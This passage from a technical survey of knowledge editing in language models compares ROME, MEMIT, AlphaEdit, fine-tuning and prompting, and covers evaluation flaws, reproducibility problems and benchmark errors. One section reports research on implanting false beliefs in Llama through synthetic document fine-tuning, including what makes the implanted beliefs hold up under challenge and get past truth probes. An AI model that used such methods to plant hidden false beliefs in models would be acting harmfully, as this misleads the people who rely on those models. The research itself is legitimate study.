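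To separate the effects of longer training and learning-rate decay, a researcher could take checkpoints at, say, 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens from a model trained at a constant learning rate. The researcher would then train each checkpoint for another 20 billion tokens in two branches with the same batches, keeping the rate constant in one and lowering it to a tenth in the other. Comparing the two constant-rate models would show the effect of longer training, and comparing the two branches from one checkpoint would show the effect of decay. If decay made a larger difference at 2 trillion tokens than at 200 billion, models trained for longer would be more sensitive to it.

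The researcher would then make the same edits in all four models with ROME, MEMIT, LoRA and a prompt. For each model, ROME and MEMIT would need a new covariance estimate and choice of layers, and LoRA would need its learning rate tuned.

Choosing the facts is harder, because all four models should know them about equally well. The researcher could use only facts whose old answer has about the same probability in each model, but this would probably leave few rare facts to test.

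## Comparisons on open-weight models with undisclosed training data

Most comparisons of editing methods use open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Their developers release finished models without the training text or intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot repeat the checkpoint experiments on them.

These models do allow other tests. Llama 3.3 70B can write code, argue a point over several turns and estimate a bakery's running costs, so researchers can check whether an edited fact affects such tasks. They can't do this with a small model that fails the tasks before the edit. Many open-weight models also come as instruction-tuned assistants, the form in which most people use language models. Fully open models have caught up in size (the largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters), but most of the comparisons below predate that release.

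Researchers can test whether Llama produces a fact before an edit, which helps them tell whether the edit modifies an existing fact or injects a new one, but they can't check whether the fact appears in the training text. If the same edit works on Llama and fails on Mistral, the difference could come from the training text, the architecture or the editing settings. ROME and MEMIT also need a sample of text to represent the model's existing knowledge, and researchers have to guess which text to use for these models.

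### Guessing what an edit should protect

ROME and MEMIT estimate the covariance matrix C from a sample of Wikipedia text. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, depends on the sample even more. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a matrix P chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys from the sample. The new weights then give (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the outputs for the sampled keys stay exactly the same. None of these methods protects directions that the sample doesn't cover.

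In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a poor sample harms editing. They edited Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Because OLMo 2 is fully open, they could estimate C from its real pretraining mix. The table gives the instruction-tuned model's percentage scores after 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch.

| Text used to estimate C | Code problems | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 14.0 | 35.2 |
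| Wikipedia portion of Dolma | 23.2 | 37.8 |
| OLMo 2's pretraining mix | 23.8 | 48.5 |

Kwon and colleagues attribute the damage to Wikipedia's narrow range of subjects, which fits the maths scores but doesn't explain the code scores, because nearly all the gain in code came from switching to a different copy of Wikipedia. The real mix also made the edits slightly worse, lowering the generalisation score from 44.3 to 38.6 per cent.

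Their own method has the model write the sample, starting each passage from one random token. This sample often worked better than the real pretraining mix, perhaps because instruction tuning had changed the model since pretraining. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits on Qwen3 8B, maths accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the model-written sample and 10.9 per cent with Wikipedia. Some of the harm that editing papers report on open-weight models may therefore come from the usual Wikipedia sample rather than the editing method.

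### Supplying the correct tokens during testing

How a researcher evaluates the edited model's answer matters at least as much. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took questions from three standard question-answering sets and kept the ones a model got wrong, so that each edit corrected a real error. Under the usual editing tests, six methods scored about 96 per cent. When Llama 2 7B Chat had to answer as it would in ordinary use, they averaged 38.5 per cent.

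One cause is teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. Suppose the correct answer to question x has tokens y₁ to yₙ. The test asks for the model's most probable token at each position i, but always after the correct preceding tokens:

ŷᵢ = the most probable token after x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁

The score is the share of positions where ŷᵢ = yᵢ. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens ŷ₁, …, ŷᵢ₋₁ instead.

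If each name is one token, the edit to "Rishi Sunak" can fail and still score 50 per cent under teacher forcing. In free generation, the model would still produce "Boris Johnson". Under teacher forcing, the test marks "Boris" wrong but then supplies "Rishi" as context for the next token. The model predicts "Sunak", as it might have done before the edit, and so gets one of the two tokens right.

Teacher forcing does not inflate a perfect score in this way. If every token in the correct answer is the most probable one given the correct tokens before it, a model that always picks its most probable token will produce the same answer unaided. Teacher forcing gives credit for partly correct answers, so it inflates the scores of weak methods most.

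Yang and colleagues also changed the other parts of the test one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
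| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model marks the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut-off at the correct answer's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The usual test stops generation once the output has as many tokens as the correct answer, which hides any text that would follow. Removing this cut-off lowered ROME's score by 23 points, and removing teacher forcing lowered it by 8. One edited model answered a question about the first woman nominated to India's upper house with "Mary Kom", as the edit required, but then generated text about the Olympics. Others kept repeating the answer.

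Whether that counts as a failed correction depends on the purpose. The new answer is in the weights, so a researcher who wants to know where a model stores facts might accept it, but a user who reads the whole reply would be less satisfied. The 38.5 per cent figure also averages methods with very different scores. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT scored between 55 and 61 per cent, while GRACE scored 1 per cent. GRACE is the worst method in the bottom row of the table, though it looks like one of the best in the top row.

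Under the stricter test, the methods averaged 56 per cent on CounterFact's false facts and 39 per cent on the genuine corrections. This fits the earlier finding, which Hase and colleagues cite, that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. The two sets also contain different kinds of question, so the comparison is loose.

### How scoring and batch size change the ranking

If one method is better than another, it should still rank higher when the scoring changes. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tested this in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two old and fairly weak models. GPT-J was trained on the public Pile, but the study is about scoring and doesn't make use of that.

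They compared MEMIT, LoRA and two kinds of in-context editing. One puts every new fact in the prompt, and the other searches the new facts and adds the four closest to the question. The scoring rules were the ones that the main test sets already use:

- **Token by token**, the average under teacher forcing described above.
- **Two answers**, the loose efficacy test, which compares the wanted answer only with the original one.
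- **Generated text**, which looks for the wanted answer anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

The table gives GPT-J's scores, in per cent, after 16 edits at once.

| Test set and scoring | Four closest facts in prompt | All facts in prompt | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, two answers | 80.0 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| CounterFact, token by token | 36.5 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
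| CounterFact, generated text | 50.5 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| MQuAKE, token by token | 33.0 | 34.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| MQuAKE, generated text | 21.3 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| RippleEdits, token by token | 62.1 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 35.3 |
| RippleEdits, generated text | 50.0 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 53.7 | 54.3 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT is the best method by the two-answer rule, which is the rule its designers chose, and the worst token by token.

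On RippleEdits, the test set from Cohen and colleagues, every method improves on the unedited model when scored token by token, but none does when scored on generated text. This is partly because the set includes facts that an edit should leave alone, and an unedited model gets all of those right by design. Averaging over both kinds of question can make editing look pointless even when it works on the facts it was meant to change.

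Testing a model on the text it generates comes closest to ordinary use, but searching that text for a string can count wrong answers as correct. For a question about where Alcide De Gasperi worked, one edited model generated a description of his career in parliament, followed by a statement that he was born in Rome. The search found "Rome" and counted the answer as correct. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that such false matches became more common once the text ran past about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, the search agreed with the human raters on roughly 90 per cent of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model used to grade the answers agreed with them slightly more often.

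The number of edits also matters. With up to 64 facts, in-context editing did well and beat MEMIT on the harder test sets. At 512, the facts no longer fitted in the models' context windows, and in-context editing's scores on CounterFact fell sharply. MEMIT's scores fell less as the batch grew, and it reduced performance on general language tests the least. LoRA reduced that performance the most, though Pohl and colleagues had tuned it for batches of 16, and other settings might have worked better for larger ones.

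The methods rank differently again when edits are made one after another. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 single edits in sequence to each of three models. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT then gave the right answer at most 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 23 to 53 per cent for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning worked best one edit at a time, whereas MEMIT worked best when all the edits were made in one batch. A developer who corrects a model daily could therefore have good reason to choose a different method from one who corrects it once a year.

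### More training examples about one fact

The edits described so far each used one statement of the new fact. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training examples, using 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. They used AlphaEdit for editing and a method called ReLearn for unlearning, on 13 models from six families with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters.

The test covers four subjects, with one central fact in each. In biology, for example, an edit changes the date of the discovery of DNA's double helix from 1953 to 1955. A language model wrote questions about each fact at three levels, from the general topic (the "root") to specific applications (the "leaves"). Here, ReLearn trains the model being edited towards the new version of the fact, so this "unlearning" replaces the old answer instead of only removing it.

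Luo and colleagues conclude that editing enforces new facts more strongly but puts other knowledge at risk, while unlearning is safer and changes less. Their appendix gives the supporting scores. The table shows those for edits at the root level, averaged over the four subjects. The middle columns give the percentage of questions on which the model chose the wanted answer, and the last two give accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

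| Model | Wanted answer, 1 example | Wanted answer, 1,000 examples | MMLU, 1 example | MMLU, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 6 | 51 | 31 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 17 | 63 | 63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 17 | 75 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 39 | 81 | 81 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 36 | 38 | 82 | 24 |

Every question has four options, so random guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. Capable models can start below that, presumably because they choose the true answer.

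The edits have probably broken Gemma 2B, although it seems to learn the new facts best. After 1,000 examples it scores 45.83 per cent in biology and history, 54.17 in economics, 58.33 in physics and 22.95 on MMLU. Edited versions of Gemma 7B and both Mistral models get several of the same scores, to the second decimal. That would happen if the models answered "A" to every question, since A is the right answer to 22.95 per cent of MMLU's questions. Some of the large gains that Luo and colleagues report for editing are therefore likely to have arisen only because the wanted answer happened to be option A.

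The results are most convincing for Llama 3.3 70B, where editing roughly doubled the model's score on the new facts and left its MMLU score unchanged. Unlearning with the same number of examples raised the model's root-level average by less than two points.

Other results in the study are weaker than they look. The scores move in steps of 4.17 points, which implies 24 questions per test. On Llama 3 8B, editing scores 25 per cent and LoRA 16.7 per cent, a difference of two questions. For AlphaEdit and ReLearn, accuracy is identical at 1,000 and 10,000 examples, although the paper's measures of internal change differ. The levelling-off after 1,000 examples therefore can't be relied on. With MEND, another editing method, root-level accuracy in biology fell from 38.9 per cent at 1,000 examples to 20.3 per cent at 10,000.

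The claim that editing spreads too far and unlearning not far enough has a problem in how the two measures are defined. Luo and colleagues calculate both from accuracy on two-step questions, using 1 minus the accuracy as over-spreading for editing and the accuracy itself as under-spreading for unlearning. If accuracy were 25 per cent after either method, editing would score 75 for over-spreading and unlearning would score 25 for under-spreading.

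History was the subject most resistant to change, but each subject had only one central fact, so this is weak evidence about history in general. The history fact was that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, and English text probably repeats that date far more often than the year the double helix was discovered. Frequency could explain the result, as it did for Krishnan and colleagues' invented people. A researcher could check this by making the same edits on Olmo 3, whose training data is public.

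### How deeply a model adopts a false claim

A model can choose a new answer from a list without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues tried to measure how deeply a model adopts a claim, which they call "belief depth", by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared synthetic document fine-tuning, AlphaEdit and a system prompt. For the system prompt, they used the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be convincing.

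One group of tests measures whether the model applies the claim in tasks that don't mention it. If the claim is that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model classifies each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the count leaves out unclear answers. Models given the claim through the prompt or the synthetic documents usually passed, except with the most implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit largely failed.

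In another group of tests, the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with the claim in the prompt often gave it up, while those trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and some cited details from the documents to defend it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests on Qwen3 32B, the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

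The pressure tests give training an advantage over prompting, because a system prompt is an instruction that a later instruction to use common sense can reasonably override. The claims were also all false. Common sense would more often support a true correction, so these results may understate how well in-context editing holds up when the new fact is right.

The last group uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, here to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly labelled the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from a prompt or from documents. In a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false claims,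 but missed all the implanted events dated after the model's training text ended and three of five false events from shortly before that.

A probe flagging an implanted claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web text does, and the probe could be picking up on that. A claim that passes the probe isn't necessarily believed either, because a follow-up post, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, reports that this kind of training makes true and false statements harder to separate in general. Slocum and colleagues guard against this second problem by also requiring their probes to classify genuine facts correctly.

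AlphaEdit's poor results come partly from the task. It edits one subject-object pair at a time, but the claims were stories several paragraphs long, so the researchers had to break them into single sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Calling it "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" does, but AlphaEdit takes its key from the vector at the subject's last token, which then also carries the added context. Using more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently improve the results. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story, but not that it implants single facts shallowly.

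With the total fixed at 40,000 synthetic documents, a wider range of documents hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on indirect tests. Consistency with the main description mattered more than realism, and naming respected institutions as sources made no difference. Labeling every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened the effect only for the most implausible claims.

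Those claims remained fragile in other ways. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Slocum and colleagues didn't have the original model's training text, so they estimated how plausible each claim was from the probability the model assigned to it. This accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most tests (r² near 0.6). A low probability could mean that the training text often states the opposite, or that the claim conflicts with many other facts, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the model's output alone.

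### Agreement and conflict with the controlled suites

In both kinds of model, a changed answer often doesn't carry over to related facts. With the small models, it was unclear whether this was due to the editing method or because the model had never connected the facts. Llama 3.3 70B had connected them, since it applied the cake claim to safety rules and budgets when given the claim in a prompt or trained on synthetic documents. When AlphaEdit fails in the same model, the method is therefore the more likely cause. Low rank probably doesn't fully explain Hase and colleagues' result, because Slocum and colleagues got strong results from rank-1 LoRA when they trained for ten passes instead of one.

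In these results, a model's existing knowledge also affected how easily its beliefs could be changed. Rare facts were easier to remove from OLMo and easier to override in *LMEnt*, and plausible claims were easier to implant in Llama. The planted-belief Olmo 3 model was trained on the same kind of documents about cakes, which shows that researchers could run a similar test on a model for which they can count the training text that contradicts the planted claims.

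Training on synthetic documents succeeded here, while training on false biology papers failed in Deep Ignorance, probably because of differences in how the documents were made. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that their false papers were inconsistent with each other, and the finding that consistency drives success in Llama supports this explanation.

A false statement in the prompt often failed to override well-learned facts in *LMEnt*'s 1-billion-parameter model, yet prompting made Llama 3.3 70B treat most claims as true. Llama is far larger, and its developers trained it to follow instructions. Its result also comes from the best of 20 persuasive prompts, while the smaller model's prompt contained only one false sentence. Testing both prompts on Olmo 3's base and instruction-tuned models would show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

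The studies disagree most about side effects. In the invented-fact models of Hase and colleagues and of Iofinova and Alistarh, changing one fact did little harm to unrelated ones, and Yang and colleagues found the same for single edits to Llama and Mistral models. In Luo and colleagues' study, editing with ten examples about one fact reduced both Mistral models to chance level on MMLU. The Qwen models were mostly unharmed, and so was Llama 3.3 70B. Size can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B is smaller than Mistral Large. The most likely cause seems to be that the AlphaEdit settings were unsuitable for some model families, but differences in architecture or training text would produce the same pattern.

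## Why editing results are hard to reproduce

Two groups that report results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B may have run different experiments, because each had to obtain code, compute statistics from sample text, choose settings and pick a version of the test set. In several documented cases, one of these steps changed the result by more than the usual gap between two editing methods.

### A mismatched key in ROME's code

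When researchers used ROME to make many edits in sequence, a single edit would sometimes break the model. The model then repeated one word whatever the prompt, lost its earlier edits and could not take new ones. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found nothing in ROME's formula to explain the large weight changes these edits made. They then compared the formula with the code ROME's designers released.

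The formula uses one key for the subject, averaged over versions of the prompt with random openings. Call this key k̄, and let kₚ be the key for the prompt on its own. The formula and the code make different changes to W:

Formula: Δ = (v∗ − Wk̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk̄)

Code: Δ = (v∗ − Wkₚ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkₚ)

The denominator in the formula combines k̄ with itself, so it is always positive. The code combines k̄ with kₚ instead, so its denominator can be close to zero, which makes the change very large. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k̄ is (1, 0) and kₚ is (0.02, 1), the denominator is 1 in the formula and 0.02 in the code. For the same gap, the code then makes a change 50 times as large.

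The usual efficacy test can't detect this because it uses the plain prompt. Multiplying the code's Δ by kₚ cancels the denominator, so the edited matrix returns exactly v∗ for that prompt.

Gupta and colleagues tried two corrections, one with k̄ everywhere and one with kₚ everywhere. The table gives the overall CounterFact score.

| Version of ROME | GPT-2 XL, single edits | GPT-J, single edits | GPT-J, 5,000 edits in sequence |
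|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 89.35 | 89.32 | 57.53 |
| Average key everywhere | 89.18 | 92.22 | 80.20 |
| Prompt key everywhere | 87.15 | 91.42 | 75.64 |

The single edits to GPT-2 XL gave no reason to suspect the code, because each started from a fresh model and a few disastrous edits barely affected the average. In a sequence, one such edit ruins all the rest. The score of 57.53 is also worse than it looks, because it comes from the loose test, on which a broken model with no preference between the old and new answers would score about 50.

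*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the correction, using the average key k̄ everywhere, kept models stable, but the edits that had previously caused a collapse now mostly failed on the plain prompt. For the subjects of those edits, k̄ is very different from the plain prompt's key, kₚ. Putting one of the random openings before the test prompt raised the efficacy of these edits to 100 per cent, but generalisation was only 17 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 33 per cent in GPT-J.

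### Rerunning AlphaEdit

Running a method's original code doesn't always reproduce its published results. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran AlphaEdit's official code on the same three models as the original paper, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity were within about two points of the published figures. Consistency, which compares the model's generated text with reference text about the new answer, differed more. On Llama 3 8B, the published score was 32.40 and the rerun gave 3.44.

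Suresh and Hariharan found a possible cause in a custom text-generation function. The function handles several prompts at once and sets its starting window by the length of the shortest, which may misalign the stored internal states for longer ones. Replacing it with a standard function brought the unedited models closer to their published scores, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the rest of the gap came from the code or from damage done by the edits.

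They also report that AlphaEdit fails on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, and suggest that differences in architecture are responsible. The Phi-3 result is doubtful. Before editing, a working model should prefer true answers to the planned false ones. The other models gave the false answer a higher probability only 8 to 22 per cent of the time, but Phi-3 did so 46 per cent of the time. It also gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities as completions. This pattern looks more like a fault in loading or scoring the model than a failure of AlphaEdit.

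GPT-J's efficacy scores are just as hard to believe. They fell from 99.8 per cent after 2,000 edits to 48.3 per cent after 5,000, then rose to 97.8 per cent after 10,000. The last figure covers all 10,000 edits, so the model would have had to regain thousands of lost facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. A fault in the 5,000-edit run seems more likely, and repeating that run would show whether there was one.

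### The sample behind the covariance matrix

The sample text used to estimate the covariance matrix C can also change the size of an edit's side effects. In the earlier two-coordinate example of ROME, C had entries of 100 and 1, and an edit to the key (1, 1) moved the output for (1, 0) by about 1 per cent of the gap. If another sample gave entries of 100 and 4, the same edit would move that output by about 4 per cent.

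The bigger risk is that the sample misses a direction the model uses. For example, if the model uses the second coordinate mainly for programming and the sample contains no code, C will have a small entry for that coordinate, and the formula will put nearly all of the change there. C also affects how well an edit generalises to reworded prompts. Rewording a prompt changes its key slightly, and *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) shows mathematically that C⁻¹ magnifies the part of that difference that lies along rarely used directions.

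MEMIT's designers used about 44 million tokens for each edited layer. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta and colleagues put the cost on one GPU at 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama 2 7B, and asked how much of it was necessary. The matrix that MEMIT inverts is a sum of terms, one for each key:

λ Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + Σ kⱼkⱼᵀ

The first sum covers the sampled keys and the second the edited ones. Each term has rank one, so a matrix with d rows has an inverse only if the sums include at least d independent keys. For GPT-J, d is 16,384, so with one edit the theoretical minimum is 16,383 sampled tokens, less than 0.04 per cent of the usual number.

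Editing got worse at this minimum, and for Llama 2 the matrix sometimes could not be inverted because the sampled keys were not independent. With twice the minimum, GPT-J's scores nearly matched those from the full sample. Llama 2 needed about ten times the minimum, only about 0.25 per cent of 44 million tokens, and MEMIT also needed a small stabilising term for batches of fewer than ten edits. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum for all models.

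The evaluation covers only the edited facts, reworded prompts and neighbouring facts from CounterFact. It does not cover sequential edits or general ability, where a poor sample would probably do the most harm. The recommendation is safe for quick experiments on efficacy, but the scores are not evidence that a small sample preserves a model's mathematical ability.

Sample sizes now vary widely. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, machine-translated for other languages. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses about 5 million keys per layer. The models it edits fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and masking the sample text the same way improved results on reworded prompts by 2.6 points. *AnyEdit++* (2026) lists its source, its weight λ of 15,000 and a sample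 size of 100,000. That size could still be misread, because a "sample" can be an article or a token. Kwon and colleagues took 100,000 Wikipedia articles for their baseline, which came to 54.8 million tokens.

Leaving out the time this step takes can also distort speed comparisons. *LOKI* (2026) plots editing times for MEMIT and AlphaEdit without this step and states that including it would make both much slower. For GPT-J, 36 hours spread over 1,000 edits adds about 130 seconds to each.

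### Sampling the real training data

In the comparison described in the previous section, Kwon and colleagues estimated C from OLMo 2's real pretraining mix. They computed a separate matrix from 100,000 tokens of each of the mix's five sources, then combined the matrices, weighting each by its source's share of the mix. Web text makes up about 95 per cent. Using separate matrices matters because a single sample of 100,000 tokens from the whole mix would have included only about 100 from Wikipedia.

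Maths scores were much higher with a 500,000-token sample of the real mix than with a 54.8-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The real-mix sample's smaller size can't explain the gain, but a larger sample of the same mix might have raised scores further.

The code scores are less reliable because the test has only 164 problems and the model attempted each one once. It solved 23 (14%) with the usual Wikipedia sample and 38 (23%) with the Wikipedia text from Dolma. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the 9-point gap. Repeating the test with several samples from each source would show how much of the gap is real.

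### How a weak baseline changed the ranking

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that researchers have usually considered fine-tuning a poor editing method because they were running it badly. The common code trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times.

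They compared the two orders with everything else fixed, and each update used one fact in both cases. The table shows percentage scores for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE questions. General ability is the average score on five tests, which was 57.3 for the unedited model.

| Method | Edits correct, one fact at a time | Edits correct, repeated passes | General ability, one fact at a time | General ability, repeated passes |
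|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 | 1.0 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 23.5 |

FT-M is plain fine-tuning of a chosen layer, and AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. Changing only the order took AdaLoRA from useless to competitive. RoseLoRA has a separate problem, because it lets training change too few weights. So does FT-L, which trains on only the last token of each answer and so can't teach the model "Rishi Sunak" if the name takes two tokens.

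To see why the usual order gave poor results, Yang and colleagues split 1,000 edits into five groups and trained FT-M on them in turn. Afterwards, the model answered 96 per cent of the last group correctly but only 51 per cent of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. When they trained with repeated passes instead, the model scored between 97 and 99 per cent on all five groups.

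They then tuned fine-tuning further by testing 160 combinations of layer and module on Llama 3 8B alone, and chose the second feed-forward matrix in layer 22. This version, which also used larger batches, beat the best of six specialised methods by an average of 34 points across three models and three datasets. An earlier paper, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), had already matched or beaten specialised editors on large sets of edits by making two small changes to ordinary training.

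The 34-point lead needs careful interpretation because the test is meant to represent edits that arrive over time, but the fine-tuned model trained on all 3,000 together. Yang and colleagues reply that a developer could retrain on the growing set whenever an edit arrives. At their reported 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining after each of the 3,000 edits would take about 14 days of computing. Retraining after every 100 would take about three and a half hours and would be fine for most purposes.

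The specialised methods may also have had worse settings. AlphaEdit got 64.5 per cent of ZsRE edits right on Llama 3 8B but only 2.7 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B. Suresh and Hariharan report 96.8 per cent on Qwen2.5 3B. Their test had fewer edits and didn't require the model to generate its answer, but a gap that large suggests the settings differed in quality too. AlphaEdit needs a threshold to decide which directions count as unused, and Kwon and colleagues chose it separately for each model.

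### Errors in MQuAKE

A correct editing method can fail a test if the test's own answers are wrong. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited MQuAKE, the main test of whether edits carry over to multi-step questions. MQuAKE's creators, a different group, confirmed the findings.

Most of the errors come from making many edits at once. For example, one case changes Kamal Haasan's citizenship to American, while the expected answer in another depends on his real citizenship. If a researcher makes the first edit and then asks the second question, a model that applied the edit correctly will be marked wrong. The table shows how many such conflicts there are in the standard 3,000-case version.

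| Cases edited | Edited cases with a conflict | Unedited cases with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 2,013 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 |
| 2,000 | 619 | 910 |
| 3,000 | 998 | 0 |

The audit found conflicts in 998 of the 3,000 cases (33 per cent) when all of them are edited, and this figure applies to many published results. In MQuAKE-T, a smaller set of real changes over time, 100 edits conflict with 1,421 of the 1,868 cases (76 per cent). The 76 per cent figure matters only if researchers also test the unedited cases, and most papers don't. Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue that they should, since a deployed model has far more unedited facts than edited ones.

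Another 672 of the 3,000 cases have questions that leave out a step. For instance, "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?" is meant to be about the religion of his employer. An edit to his employer should change the expected answer, but the question doesn't mention his employer. The audit also found four duplicates and one contradiction, in which one edit changes the maker of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo and another changes it to Fiat.

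These errors don't overturn MQuAKE's best-known result. Zhong and colleagues reported that GPT-J answered about 43 per cent of the multi-step questions before editing and about 8 per cent after editing with ROME. They edited one case at a time for that comparison, so conflicts between cases can't have caused the drop.

The errors do affect comparisons between methods when many edits are made. With 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model, MeLLo, the method proposed with MQuAKE, scored 14.4 per cent on the original data and 14.6 per cent on the corrected data. The auditors' own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1 to 57.4 per cent, so bad labels had hidden about half of the gap between the two methods.

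Several corrected versions of MQuAKE now exist. *DeepEdit* (2024) removed the conflicting cases and kept 2,002. MQuAKE's official second version fixes conflicts between edited cases but not the incomplete questions. The audit's main version keeps all 3,000 cases by hiding conflicting edits for each question. This works for methods that look up edits in a separate memory, but methods that change the weights, such as ROME, can't temporarily undo an edit, so they need a separate set of 6,334 cases.

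The auditors also revised their data after running their experiments and could not rerun all of them before publication, so some published scores may come from an earlier version of the data than the one people download. Later papers don't always make clear which version they used. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes its test set as all 3,000 cases and mentions no correction. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) counts 1,825 cases in MQuAKE-T, 43 fewer than the audit did.

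### Variation between random seeds

An editing result may depend on which training run produced the model, even with the same code, settings and test. A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia's smaller models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals.

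Average accuracy on ordinary tests was similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is how often two models give the same answer and e is how often they would do so by chance. κ settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly, e is 0.25, so two models with κ = 0.5 agree on 62.5 per cent of questions. These models are small and often guess, so larger ones may agree more.

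Two models trained with different random seeds may have learned different facts even if their accuracy is equal. The same editing request could then modify a fact in one model and inject it into the other, which never learned it. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were also outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower final accuracy. A researcher who edited one of them could blame the editing method for a problem with the model.

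van der Wal and colleagues did no editing. Making the same 1,000 edits in all ten 410-million-parameter models would be a cheap way to find out how much scores vary between training runs. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so the suite can't show which of the two matters more.

The error ranges in editing papers usually leave out differences in pretraining. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) averages over three seeds and reports standard deviations of about one point or less for MEMIT's efficacy. But it edits released models such as Llama 2 7B, so those deviations can't reflect differences in pretraining. Suresh and Hariharan give standard errors over 2,000 edits, which reflect only the choice of facts.

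### Changing models and missing data

The name of a fully open model doesn't always identify it. In January 2023 EleutherAI renamed the Pythia models to reflect their total parameter counts, so the model first released as Pythia 350M became Pythia 410M. That April it replaced the suite with retrained versions, partly because three of the original models had been trained with batches twice as large as the others. The old weights remain available with "v0" in their names, and a paper from early 2023 may have used either set.

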